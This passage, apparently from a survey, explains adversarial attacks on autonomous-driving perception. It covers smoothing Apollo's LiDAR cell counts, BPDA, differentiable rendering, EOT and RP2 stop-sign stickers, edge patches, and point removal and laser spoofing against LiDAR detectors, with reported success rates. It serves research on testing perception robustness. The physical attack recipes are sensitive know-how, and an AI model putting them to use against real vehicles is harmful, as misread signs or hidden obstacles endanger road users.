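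LiDAR simulators usually compute $R$ by ray casting, which follows each laser beam to the first surface it hits. The distance along the beam changes smoothly as that surface moves closer or further away, but jumps at the edge of an object. Suppose a beam hits a panel 10 m away, 1 mm below its top edge, and the wall behind the panel is 25 m away. Lowering the panel by 0.5 mm doesn't change the reading, so the derivative with respect to the panel's height is zero, but lowering it by 2 mm changes the reading from 10 m to 25 m. The same happens in camera images when a small rotation of an object uncovers some of the background.

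Preprocessing causes more trouble. Apollo divides the ground into a grid and describes each cell by eight numbers, including the count of points in it, their maximum and mean height, and whether it contains any points. Moving a point sideways within its cell changes none of these numbers, but when the point crosses into another cell, the counts of the two cells each change by one. Rounding image brightness to whole levels has the same effect, because the output is flat almost everywhere and jumps from one level to the next.

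The network itself rarely blocks the gradient, since its designers needed derivatives to train it. The processing after the network introduces jumps again. A filter that discards overlapping boxes lets the gradient through to the score of the box it keeps, but the choice of box changes abruptly. Cao and colleagues' 2019 study describes several thresholds in Apollo that also cause jumps. The system groups only cells whose "objectness" score exceeds 0.5, and then keeps a group only if its average confidence is above 0.1 and it contains more than three LiDAR points. A tracker combines the remaining boxes over several frames.

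The simplest way to handle this last part of the path is to leave it out of the search. Cao and colleagues defined their loss on the network's raw confidence in the area of the object, before any grouping, just as Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues applied theirs to candidate boxes before the overlap filter. Researchers then have to run each result through the complete system to check whether the object really disappears. Cao and colleagues also left out tracking and searched on single frames.

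### Making a hard cell count smooth

The search cannot skip the preprocessing, because it lies between the object and the network. Cao and colleagues replaced the hard cell count with a smooth one. In one dimension, suppose a cell runs from 0 to 1 and a single point lies at position $u$ in its right half. The hard count is 1 when $u$ is below 1 and 0 when $u$ is above 1, so its slope inside the cell is zero.

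Their first replacement splits the point between neighbouring cells according to its distance from their centres. At $u=0.8$ the point is 0.3 from the centre of its own cell, which receives a count of 0.7, while the next cell receives 0.3. Moving the point to the right now shifts weight steadily from its own cell to the next, and the slope of its own cell's count is $-1$. However, both counts are off by 0.3. In three dimensions the weights multiply, so a point that is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from the centre along the three axes adds only $0.7\times0.8\times0.9=0.504$ to its own cell in the network's input, where the real system adds 1.

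These errors changed the network's output, and Cao and colleagues found that objects optimised with the smooth count were harder to transfer to the real one. They therefore tried a steeper curve, which in one dimension gives the cell a count of

$$0.5-0.5\tanh\big(20\,(u-1)\big)$$

| Position of the point | Hard count (slope) | Distance-based count (slope) | Steep count (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
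| 0.60 | 1 (0) | 0.90 (−1) | 1.0000 (−0.000005) |
| 0.80 | 1 (0) | 0.70 (−1) | 0.9997 (−0.013) |
| 0.95 | 1 (0) | 0.55 (−1) | 0.88 (−4.2) |

The steep curve is nearly exact except close to the border, but it is almost flat in the rest of the cell, as any accurate copy of a step function must be. Cao and colleagues finally blended an even steeper curve with a straight line, using a parameter to set how much accuracy to give up for a usable gradient.

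The smoothed model was accurate enough to produce attacks that worked on Apollo. An object optimised for nine positions at once went undetected at all nine, both in the smoothed model and in the real system. A separate test compared the gradient search with an evolutionary search that used only loss values. With 50 cm objects, the gradient search succeeded in 32 of 45 cases and the evolutionary search in 28. With 75 cm objects, the figures were 23 and 16. The smoothed model's gradient helped, but the search without it also found most of the failures.

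### Approximating only the backward pass

Replacing a step that has no useful derivative with a smooth one changes the model under test. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this by running the real model in the forward pass and using the smooth replacement only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues developed it to test defences whose non-differentiable steps could make a model look robust when it wasn't.

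If the step $g$ changes its input only slightly, as rounding does, the identity function can serve as the stand-in. The searcher applies $g$ to the current input $\hat x$ and then computes the gradient of the rest of the model, $f$, as if $g(\hat x)$ had been the original input:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Suppose a system rounds a pixel to whole brightness levels and the loss rises by 3 with each level. The pixel starts at 102.25. The true slope is zero, so PGD would leave it there. BPDA treats the slope of rounding as 1 and obtains a gradient of 3, so the search raises the pixel in steps of 0.1. The first two steps, to 102.35 and 102.45, don't change the loss. The third raises the pixel to 102.55, which the system rounds to 103, and the loss rises by 3. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists JPEG compression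 and reducing an image's bit depth among the steps that this simple version of BPDA can get past.

Because each step is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient search. Athalye and colleagues still found it necessary, because using the stand-in on both passes made the search many times less effective against one defence and made it fail completely against another. A likely reason is that a search on a smoothed model finds inputs that fool that model but not necessarily the original, a problem Cao and colleagues also ran into. Their LiDAR attack combines the two repairs. It uses the smooth count on both passes, but for the feature that records whether a cell is empty, it keeps the hard function on the forward pass and smooths only the backward one.

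An approximate gradient is no improvement where the real gradient works. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared the two on image classifiers that imitate features of human vision, and PGD always did better with the full gradient than with BPDA. The comparison covered only two images, a panda and a frog.

### Differentiable rendering

Physical objects add another difficulty, because a search takes thousands of steps and nobody can build and scan a new object for each one. A differentiable renderer instead computes the image or point cloud from a description of the scene, and also returns the derivatives with respect to that description. Cao and colleagues (2021) attacked systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. They passed one 3D model of an object through two renderers, one for each sensor, and added together the derivatives with respect to the object's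 shape. This kept the image and point cloud consistent with a single shape, which changing them separately would not guarantee.

The same approach works for motion. To keep their altered paths drivable, Schumann and colleagues varied a vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path rather than moving its recorded positions directly. A simple motion model then converted the acceleration and curvature into positions using differentiable formulas.

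In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) measured how much such a repair improves on a search without gradients. They painted coloured rectangles on the road in the driving simulator CARLA to make a car leave its path. A neural network steered the car using only camera images. CARLA does not provide derivatives with respect to the paint, so an earlier study had used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next one. Each trial was a complete simulated drive.

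Yang and colleagues instead recorded camera frames from three drives on the unpainted road and pasted the rectangles into them. For one rectangle, the colour at pixel $n$ is

$$I(n)=\big(1-V(n)\big)\,\tilde I(n)+V(n)\,(Cx+b)$$

Here $\tilde I$ is the recorded frame, $V(n)$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, $x$ is the colour of the paint, and $C$ and $b$ convert that colour to its appearance in the frame. The derivative with respect to the colour follows directly. The outline has no general derivative, so they drew the rectangle at the next smaller and next larger value of each shape parameter and assumed the image changes linearly between the two. The steering network still received the frame with the actual rectangle, so this approximation, too, affects only the backward pass.

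The tests covered 40 stretches of road on which the car committed no infraction when the road was unpainted. Both methods had 1,000 iterations. Bayesian optimisation needed 1,000 simulated drives and 7 to 25 hours for each stretch. The gradient method called the simulator 61 times, mostly to calibrate positions and colours, and took up to 2.5 hours. The final tests of both methods used the full simulator.

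| Rectangles (parameters) | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, gradient | Infractions, Bayesian | Infractions, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 3 (21) | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 5 (35) | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

Deviation is the average distance between the paths with and without the paint. The infraction score adds up penalty points, for example 2 for a lane violation and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. With one rectangle, the gradient method and Bayesian optimisation produced nearly equal deviations. Adding more rectangles helped the gradient method but made almost no difference to Bayesian optimisation.

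The gradient method needed fewer simulated drives because it ran on pasted frames, not because it used gradients, and Bayesian optimisation could have run on pasted frames too. The gradient method's lead in infractions also depended on using three recorded drives, two of which had small steering errors added so that the search would allow for the car's corrections. With only one drive and five rectangles, its infraction score fell to 4.17, below Bayesian optimisation's 4.73, although its deviation of 1.23 was still clearly the higher of the two.

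### Mixing sampling with descent

Even an excellent renderer cannot remove jumps in the loss that come from the scene itself. When a traffic sign turns and uncovers the background, the loss can change abruptly, and PGD may get stuck on the side of the jump where the loss is lower. *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, 2023) combines gradient steps with an evolutionary algorithm, covariance matrix adaptation (CMA). The method draws several candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the scene parameters, which lets the search cross jumps, and improves each candidate locally with a few steps of PGD. It then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the highest loss, and repeats.

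The test used 3D models of 56 traffic signs and a differentiable renderer. In one setting, the search could vary seven parameters of the camera's pose and the light's position. In the other, it could vary 17 parameters, including the light's colour and the sign's shininess. Each parameter could change by up to 20% of its range. The classifier was about 95% accurate on unaltered scenes. Every method could use up to 225 evaluations.

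| Search | Accuracy left, 7 parameters | Accuracy left, 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 60% | 38% |
| CMA without gradients | 53% | 32% |
| Random starts with PGD | 51% | 23% |
| CMA with PGD | 46% | 20% |

Gradients made little difference with seven parameters and more with 17, which matches the pattern in CARLA. The budget slightly favors gradients, because it counts a gradient step as one evaluation even though the step also needs a backward pass. None of the searches was close to exhaustive, since running PGD from a grid of starting points, with about 15,300 evaluations, reduced accuracy in the seven-parameter setting to 27%.

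The mixed method also suits problems where only some variables have a gradient. A search that places a small patch on an image can differentiate with respect to the patch's colours but not its location, which moves in whole pixels. Venkatesh and colleagues used sampling for the location and PGD for the colours. On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and about 50 evaluations, the classifier's accuracy was 22% under this method, compared with 52% when CMA searched over location and colours jointly.

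### Newer sensor simulation

In recent work on LiDAR, Cheng and colleagues still used gradients but made the procedure easier to repeat. They placed a ball with 162 corner points on a car's roof, computed where each laser beam met the ball's surface, and used gradient descent to move the corner points. Their code is public and works with five detectors. They also 3D-printed one of the resulting objects and tested it with a physical LiDAR.

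*FGGS-LiDAR* (2025) focuses on fast simulation of LiDAR in scenes stored as Gaussian splats, which represent a place as many small, soft-edged blobs, usually fitted to photographs. A graphics processor uses one thread per beam to find the first surface the beam hits, and can run thousands of simulated environments in parallel. Simulation at this speed would make searches that use only outputs much faster. Bayesian optimisation took up to 25 hours in the CARLA study, largely because every trial required a new drive.

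## Traffic sign recognition

Traffic signs were among the first objects on which researchers tried adversarial search in the physical world. Anyone can attach something to a sign without access to a vehicle, and people rarely disagree about which sign they are looking at. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) explains that a vehicle reads a sign in two steps. Detection finds the sign in an image of the whole road, and classification determines its type, usually from a small crop.

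Most experiments cover only the classification of cropped signs, not finding signs in street scenes, partly because of the available data. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains 51,839 cropped images of 43 kinds of sign. LISA, a dataset from the United States, has more than 7,000 labelled signs of 47 kinds, but some kinds are so rare that researchers usually keep only the 16 or 17 most common. They normally resize the crops from both datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, the image size in the linear example.

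### From a digital change to a printed one

A change that works in an image file can fail on a real sign because the camera never records exactly the same pixels. The search in the linear example worked because each pixel's change was positive or negative to match that pixel's weight. Suppose somebody prints the altered stop sign and the camera's crop is off by one pixel. Each change is then multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the changes act like random noise, which is far too weak to cross the margin, and the classifier outputs "stop" again. In a real network neighbouring weights are related, so a one-pixel shift matters less, but the view from a moving car shifts by far more than one pixel.

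Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe further obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register very small differences in brightness. A digital search can also alter the background behind the sign, but a sticker on the sign cannot, and the background changes as the car approaches.

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok developed a method called expectation over transformation (EOT) to deal with such variation. Instead of the loss on one image, the search minimises the average loss over many conditions in which the camera might see the object. With $\eta$ for the change, $t$ for the target label and $T$ for a transformation drawn at random from a distribution $\tau$, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness, it solves

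$$\min_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\tau}\big[L(\theta;\,T(x+\eta),\,t)\big]$$

The search cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step it draws $N$ transformations and averages their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\eta}L(\theta;\,T_i(x+\eta),\,t)$$

If brightening a pixel helps in one view and hurts equally in another, the two derivatives cancel and the pixel does not change. Each transformation must be differentiable and needs its own forward and backward pass.

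A change that works in many views has to be larger than one that works in a single view. Suppose one pattern has to make the linear classifier fail on 20 crops whose weights are unrelated. The best such pattern lowers each score by only about 0.16, as with a detector's 20 candidate boxes. To cross the margin of 0.5 in a typical crop, the search would have to change each input by about 0.092, or 24 brightness steps, compared with just over four for one fixed crop. This helps explain why physical perturbations are usually visible.

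### RP2 and the stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues built the best-known search of this kind, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). In the notation used here, it solves

$$\min_{\eta}\ \lambda\|M\cdot\eta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}(\eta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\big[L(\theta;\,x_i+T_i(M\cdot\eta),\,t)\big]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the search may change the sign and 0 elsewhere. It keeps the change off the background and can confine it to a few patches that resemble graffiti. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected the result, so they first searched over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few strong changes. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive, and they placed the mask there. The factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises the size of the change within the mask.

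The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour $\hat p$ in the change, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours $p'$ in a set $P$, and then adds up the products:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p}\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

Suppose a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.1 and 0.9. A shade of 0.5 would score $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ and a shade of 0.85 would score $0.75\times0.05\approx0.04$. A shade of 0.9 would score zero, because one matching shade makes the product zero.

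The last term is the average over sampled conditions. The images $x_i$ include real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, and versions cropped, brightened or distorted in software. If the sign appears rotated in $x_i$, the function $T_i$ rotates the change to match. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they expected purely synthetic transformations to miss some physical effects.

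"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested RP2 on two classifiers, each time using the gradient of the classifier under attack. LISA-CNN, a small network, was 91% accurate on its test images, and GTSRB-CNN was 95.7% accurate. The researchers had no German stop sign for their experiments, so they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB-CNN's data with American ones.

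In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame of the video.

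| Classifier | Change | Wrong label sought | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering a stop sign | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Poster of a right-turn sign with a changed arrow | Stop | 73.3% | – |
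| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames before acting. In the three drive-by tests, a vote over all the frames would have misclassified the sign. However, the laboratory rates rest on only 15 positions each, so a single miss lowers a rate by almost seven percentage points. The positions also covered large angles only at close range, and at 25 feet and beyond the camera always faced the sign directly.

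The individual results vary more than the rates suggest. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stop sign with black and white stickers a score of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". GTSRB-CNN gave its wrong labels much higher scores, up to 0.99, but it correctly classified the altered sign as "stop" from two of the 15 positions, both at 15 degrees. EOT minimises an average, so it can produce an attack that fails in a few views if that improves the results in the rest. In the four cases where LISA-CNN did not classify the altered right-turn sign as "stop", it still misclassified it, as "yield" or "added lane".

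### Logos and blank signs

The search can also start from objects that are not traffic signs, since a car's camera records those too. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank coloured discs until a classifier labelled them as particular traffic signs. They also altered real signs for comparison. None of the classifier's 43 labels is correct for a logo, so failure has to be defined for the whole recognition system, which should ignore the logo. Their system used a confidence threshold to reject such objects. Unaltered logos mostly received low confidence scores, and their labels changed with the viewing angle, so the search had to find alterations that gave the wrong label high confidence and kept it the same across angles.

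With $M$ for the mask, $f$ for the margin loss on logits and $B$ for the number of transformed copies, they minimised

$$\frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}f\big(T_i(x+M\cdot\eta)\big)+\max\big(\|\eta\|_p,\,\ell\big)$$

The second term stops falling once the change is smaller than $\ell$. Otherwise, the search could make the change too faint to survive printing and filming. The transformations altered perspective, brightness and image size. For the blank signs, only the mask limited the change.

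In digital tests with the target's own gradient, the search produced the intended label for 85.71% of 140 altered logos and 54.34% of 440 altered traffic signs. The rates fell to 65.07% and 36.65% after random changes of view and brightness. Sitawarin and colleagues then printed two signs of each type that had done well in this simulation, put them up beside a road, and drove towards them from 25 metres away at about 16 km/h. Their software detected and cropped circular shapes in every fifth frame and passed them to the classifier.

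| Starting image | Roadside, target's gradient (mean of two signs) | Roadside, transfer (best sign) | Digital, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 92.82% | 96.68% | 7.14% |
| Logo | 52.50% | 32.73% | 14.28% |
| Blank sign | 96.51% | 97.71% | 3.33% |

Sitawarin and colleagues tested transfer by running a second network, trained on the same data, on the videos and images they had made for the first, which served as the surrogate model. The roadside transfer rates above 96% look as good as those with the target's own gradient, but each comes from a single sign that the researchers selected for its performance. Across the full set of digital examples, at most one in seven transferred. The roadside results show that someone who can test many candidates may find one that transfers, but the digital results are a better guide to how often an arbitrary candidate does.

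All the roadside rates exclude frames in which the software detected no sign. This hardly matters for an attack on a classifier, but the test therefore could not show whether a perturbation also affects detection. The detector was a conventional circle-finding algorithm with no learned weights to attack.

### The dispute over stop signs and detectors

Researchers disagreed about whether the results on cropped signs applied to a system that has to find the sign itself. In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the altered stop signs from the RP2 experiments and found that both still detected them. They objected that cropping a sign and resizing it to a fixed format removes much of the variation in distance and angle that a physical attack has to withstand. They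 also expected detectors to be harder to fool, because a detector chooses its own bounding box and the attacker cannot control exactly where it lies.

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand so that the test images matched those used in the search. They later repeated the sticker test with partly random crops that always contained most of the sign. LISA-CNN gave the intended wrong label in 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. For GTSRB-CNN, the rates were 60% and 100%. The stickers therefore worked without a perfect crop, but the classifiers still did not have to locate the sign.

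They replied more directly by extending RP2 to YOLO and taking the gradient from the detector, and they reported that the improved version worked without any cropping. *ShapeShifter* (2018), by Chen, Cornelius, Martin and Chau, did the same kind of search against Faster R-CNN. By the end of 2017, Lu's group had also fooled detectors, using large, visible patterns, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Sitawarin and colleagues observed that the *ShapeShifter* signs needed large changes too.

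These results are compatible because the signs that detectors recognised came from a search on a classifier, which was a poor surrogate for a detector, while the signs that fooled detectors came from a search on a detector's own gradient. Lu and colleagues were right that success on a classifier did not carry over to detectors, but the qualifier "currently" in their title soon proved necessary. Their objection to the size of the change still stood, since a sign that looks obviously wrong to people is more likely to be reported and replaced.

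### Do the usual test networks exaggerate success?

Researchers kept using LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN for years, usually each with its own dataset, so it was hard to tell whether a high success rate came from the attack, the network or the data. Pavlitska and colleagues separated these factors in December 2024 by training eight networks on both datasets. Three were common choices for traffic signs: the LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN designs, and CNN-STN, which can straighten a tilted image before classifying it. The other five, including ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, were general-purpose image classifiers. Every search used the gradient of the network being attacked.

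The study compared two versions of the attack. The inconspicuous version penalised bright colours and large changes so that the result would look like dirt or graffiti, while the visible version had weaker penalties. Both averaged over synthetic changes in rotation, position and colour but, unlike RP2, used no real photographs taken in varying conditions.

The digital results support the suspicion that the usual networks are easier to fool than general-purpose ones. In the inconspicuous attack on a LISA stop sign, the GTSRB-CNN design classified the sign as "speed limit 45" with 79.66% confidence, and CNN-STN did so with 88.64%. Among the general-purpose networks, ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet also mistook it for a speed limit sign, but with confidences between 31% and 47%, while MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 still recognised the stop sign. The general-purpose networks had a smaller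 advantage under the visible attack, in which ResNet18 and DenseNet reached about 90% confidence in the wrong label. Pavlitska and colleagues attacked only a stop sign and a speed limit sign, so these comparisons are rough.

In a physical test, a camera moved towards printed stop signs pinned to a white wall. The test included only the three usual networks.

| Network design | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
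|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The training data mattered at least as much as the network design. Under the same inconspicuous attack, the LISA-CNN design failed in every frame when trained on LISA but in fewer than 2% of frames when trained on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller size of LISA. The 100% attack success rate that Eykholt and colleagues reported for LISA-CNN therefore came from an unusually easy combination of network and data. Their 87.5% rate for GTSRB-CNN is harder to reconcile with the low rates in the newer study. However, the newer study is not a failed replication, because the two studies used different patterns and only RP2 included real photographs in the search.

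Digital success was also a poor predictor of physical success. CNN-STN misclassified the digital LISA stop sign with 99.99% confidence under the visible attack, but the printed version never produced the intended label. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the physical result may have been poor because the change was almost invisible, though they say this doesn't explain the whole gap between the digital and physical results.

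### Patches along the edge of a sign

A patch that covers the number or symbol on a sign is effective but easy to notice. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) restricted the patch to a narrow ring along the sign's edge, which covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the symbol intact. They trained a second network as the adversary, to generate a patch for any given sign, rather than optimising each patch separately. They trained it to lower the classifier's logit for the correct label, averaged over four random transformations, and penalised colours and textures that differ from the rest of the sign.

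This was an untargeted, white-box attack, and the training gradient passed through the target classifier. Ji and colleagues used TSRD, a dataset with 58 kinds of sign, and tested on 265 images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. The highest digital success rates in 100 rounds of training were 91.95% for MobileNetV3, 89.23% for ResNet18, 84.09% for GTSRB-CNN and 80.08% for ResNet50. These peak rates somewhat overstate the attack's performance.

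The results complicate the criticism of the usual test networks. GTSRB-CNN was only the third easiest of the four to fool, and patches made on the other three networks transferred poorly to it. General-purpose networks can evidently be easy targets too, at least when any wrong label counts as success and each image gets its own patch. In the 2024 study, an attack succeeded only if it produced one particular wrong label.

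For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed signs with patches made for GTSRB-CNN and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, head-on and at 15 degrees to either side. All four classifiers had correctly labelled the unaltered prints. The altered prints fooled GTSRB-CNN, the source of the gradient, in 78.3% of cases, MobileNetV3 in 43.3%, ResNet18 in 46.7% and ResNet50 in 51.7%. To test transfer to the other three classifiers, Ji and colleagues had chosen the patches that transferred best in the digital tests.

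The attacks succeeded less often as the camera moved away, and the distances were short even after allowing for the small size of the printed signs. A sign as wide as an A4 sheet (21 cm) looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 76 cm stop sign does from about 5.4 metres, and a car has to recognise a stop sign from much farther away than that.

### One patch, many viewpoints

Tests with a handful of camera positions leave most of a car's approach to a sign unmeasured. To cover the rest, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, photograph a real place from many sides, reconstruct it as a 3D scene made of Gaussian splats, attach a patch to an object in the scene, and render the scene from any viewpoint. The patch comes from an ordinary search on a single view and doesn't change afterwards. They then map the distances and angles at which the patch works, which they call its operational envelope.

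Yuan and Zhang checked the method by printing patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a slow sign and a speed limit sign, and taking about 305 photographs per scene. The classifier was a vision transformer, a more recent design than the networks in the early sign studies, and the search used the classifier's gradient. Yuan and Zhang compared the patches' success rates in the photographs with those in their renderings and in a simpler simulation, which warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it into the image, much as EOT does during a search.

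| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

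The pasted patch succeeded in 59.85% of close views from the side, where the real patch almost never worked. The wide angle alone can't explain this difference, because real patches did well at the same angles from 1 to 3 metres away. AdvScene matched the overall success rate to within a percentage point, but partly because errors in different ranges cancelled out. It predicted far too many successes from 3 metres or more, which is a serious limitation for road signs. Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on shorter distances, where the renderings agreed better with the photographs.

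They also used rendered scenes of everyday objects to test which parts of a physical search matter. Without EOT, patches almost never worked from views other than the one used to create them. Simulated changes in position, angle and size accounted for most of the improvement from EOT. Blur, noise and image compression on their own added almost nothing. Raising the weight of the printability penalty from zero to 0.5 made no consistent difference, so the penalty barely weakens the attack. Whether it helps with printing is unknown, because nobody printed these patches.

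Yuan and Zhang rendered 28 street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset and tried to make two modern detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, miss traffic signs by covering 20% of each sign with a patch. Detectors sometimes miss an unaltered sign when the view is poor, so Yuan and Zhang subtracted those misses. The patches caused additional misses in favourable views, but the effect faded faster with changes in viewpoint and distance than for everyday objects. The effect also depended on which way the camera moved from the original view, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and only movement in one direction makes the sign look narrower. The two detectors failed in different parts of the approach, so a patch that hides a sign from both in one frame may hide it from only one a few metres further on.

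## LiDAR object detection

The stickers and patches in the traffic sign studies work by changing colours, which has little effect on a LiDAR scan because the sensor measures the distance to a surface. To make a LiDAR detector fail, a search has to change the shape of something in the scene or alter the recorded points directly.

### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR sensor fires pulses in a fixed set of directions, and each returning pulse gives one point. Cao and colleagues, who smoothed Apollo's cell count to make a gradient search possible, simulated a common 64-beam sensor with about 2,000 horizontal angles and about 60 vertical ones. Neighbouring pulses land 3.1 cm apart horizontally at 10 m and 12.6 cm apart at 40 m, so one row across the back of a car 1.8 m wide gives about 57 points at 10 m and 14 at 40 m. Fewer rows also hit the car at 40 m, so it returns about one sixteenth as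 many points in total as it does at 10 m.

A point cloud is a list of points with no fixed length or order, but most detection networks need an input of fixed shape. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small 3D cells, called voxels. One of them, PIXOR, records only whether each cell contains a point. Pillar-based detectors such as PointPillars divide the ground into squares and summarise all the points in the column above each square. PointRCNN computes features from the individual points, without a grid. All these detectors then score candidate boxes, much as an image detector does.

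Adversarial searches designed for images don't carry over directly to LiDAR point clouds. FGSM and PGD change each pixel value independently, but a LiDAR return has to lie on its beam. At 20 m, neighbouring beams are 6.3 cm apart, so moving a point 3 cm sideways puts it in a gap between beams. Points also depend on one another, because objects hide whatever is behind them. A box on the road adds points to the scan and removes those from the road behind it. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues therefore objected that earlier attacks altered points freely and could produce point clouds that no sensor would return. Dividing the point cloud into cells also causes the zero gradients that Cao and colleagues had to fix.

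### Moving, removing and adding points

Let $P$ be the set of points $p_1,\dots,p_N$ in a scan. Perturbation sets for LiDAR mostly consist of the following changes, alone or combined.

| Change | Altered scan | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points | $\{p_i+\eta_i\}$ | $\lVert\eta_i\rVert_2\le\delta$ for every point |
| Removing points | A subset of $P$ | Share of points removed |
| Adding points | $P\cup Z$ | Number and position of the points in $Z$ |
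| Placing an object | A new scan of the changed scene | Size and position of the object |

When PGD moves a point farther than the limit, its projection shortens the displacement to the limit and keeps the direction. With a limit of 5 cm, a displacement of 6 cm forward and 8 cm left (10 cm in total) becomes 3 cm forward and 4 cm left.

Placing an object in the scene produces the most realistic scans, because a simulated sensor computes which beams hit the object and which background points it hides. The object may cause the detector to miss it, miss something else or detect it as something it isn't. *Navigating Threats*, a 2024 survey, describes roadside objects that LiDAR detectors detect as vehicles.

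A search that removes points has to decide which ones matter most. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, rank the points by saliency, the length of the loss gradient at each point:

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Suppose the loss rises by 0.3 per metre as a point moves forward, falls by 0.4 per metre as it moves left, and doesn't change with its height. The point's saliency is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$. The search deletes the points with the highest saliency, then recalculates it for the rest, because each deletion changes the gradients of the others.

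Saliency is only an approximate guide to the effect of deleting a point, because the gradient describes the effect of moving it slightly. The gradient of Apollo's hard cell count is zero, yet deleting a point lowers the count by one. Saliency can also overstate a point's effect in a pillar-based detector that keeps only the highest value of each feature in a column. If two points supply values of 0.90 and 0.89, the whole gradient goes to the first point, but deleting it lowers the feature by only 0.01.

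Removing even a small share of a scan can erase an object. In a scan of 30,000 points, 1.5% is 450 points. Tu and colleagues left out cars with fewer than 10 points, so a car in their data could have as few as 10. If a search deletes every point on a distant car, a detector that reports no car there is right about its input but wrong about the street. The requirement has to specify whether this counts as a failure, as it does for a stop sign covered until nobody can read it.

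### False points in front of a car

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) investigated whether laser pulses aimed at the sensor could make Apollo report a vehicle that wasn't there. They had white-box access to Apollo's perception software. Indoors, their laser reliably produced 60 false points within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, whereas a real vehicle nearby may return as many as a thousand.

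They first tried to create an obstacle without optimisation. They added recorded false points to a scan at 100 angles around the car and then tried 100 random patterns of 160 points. Apollo did not report an obstacle in any of these tests.

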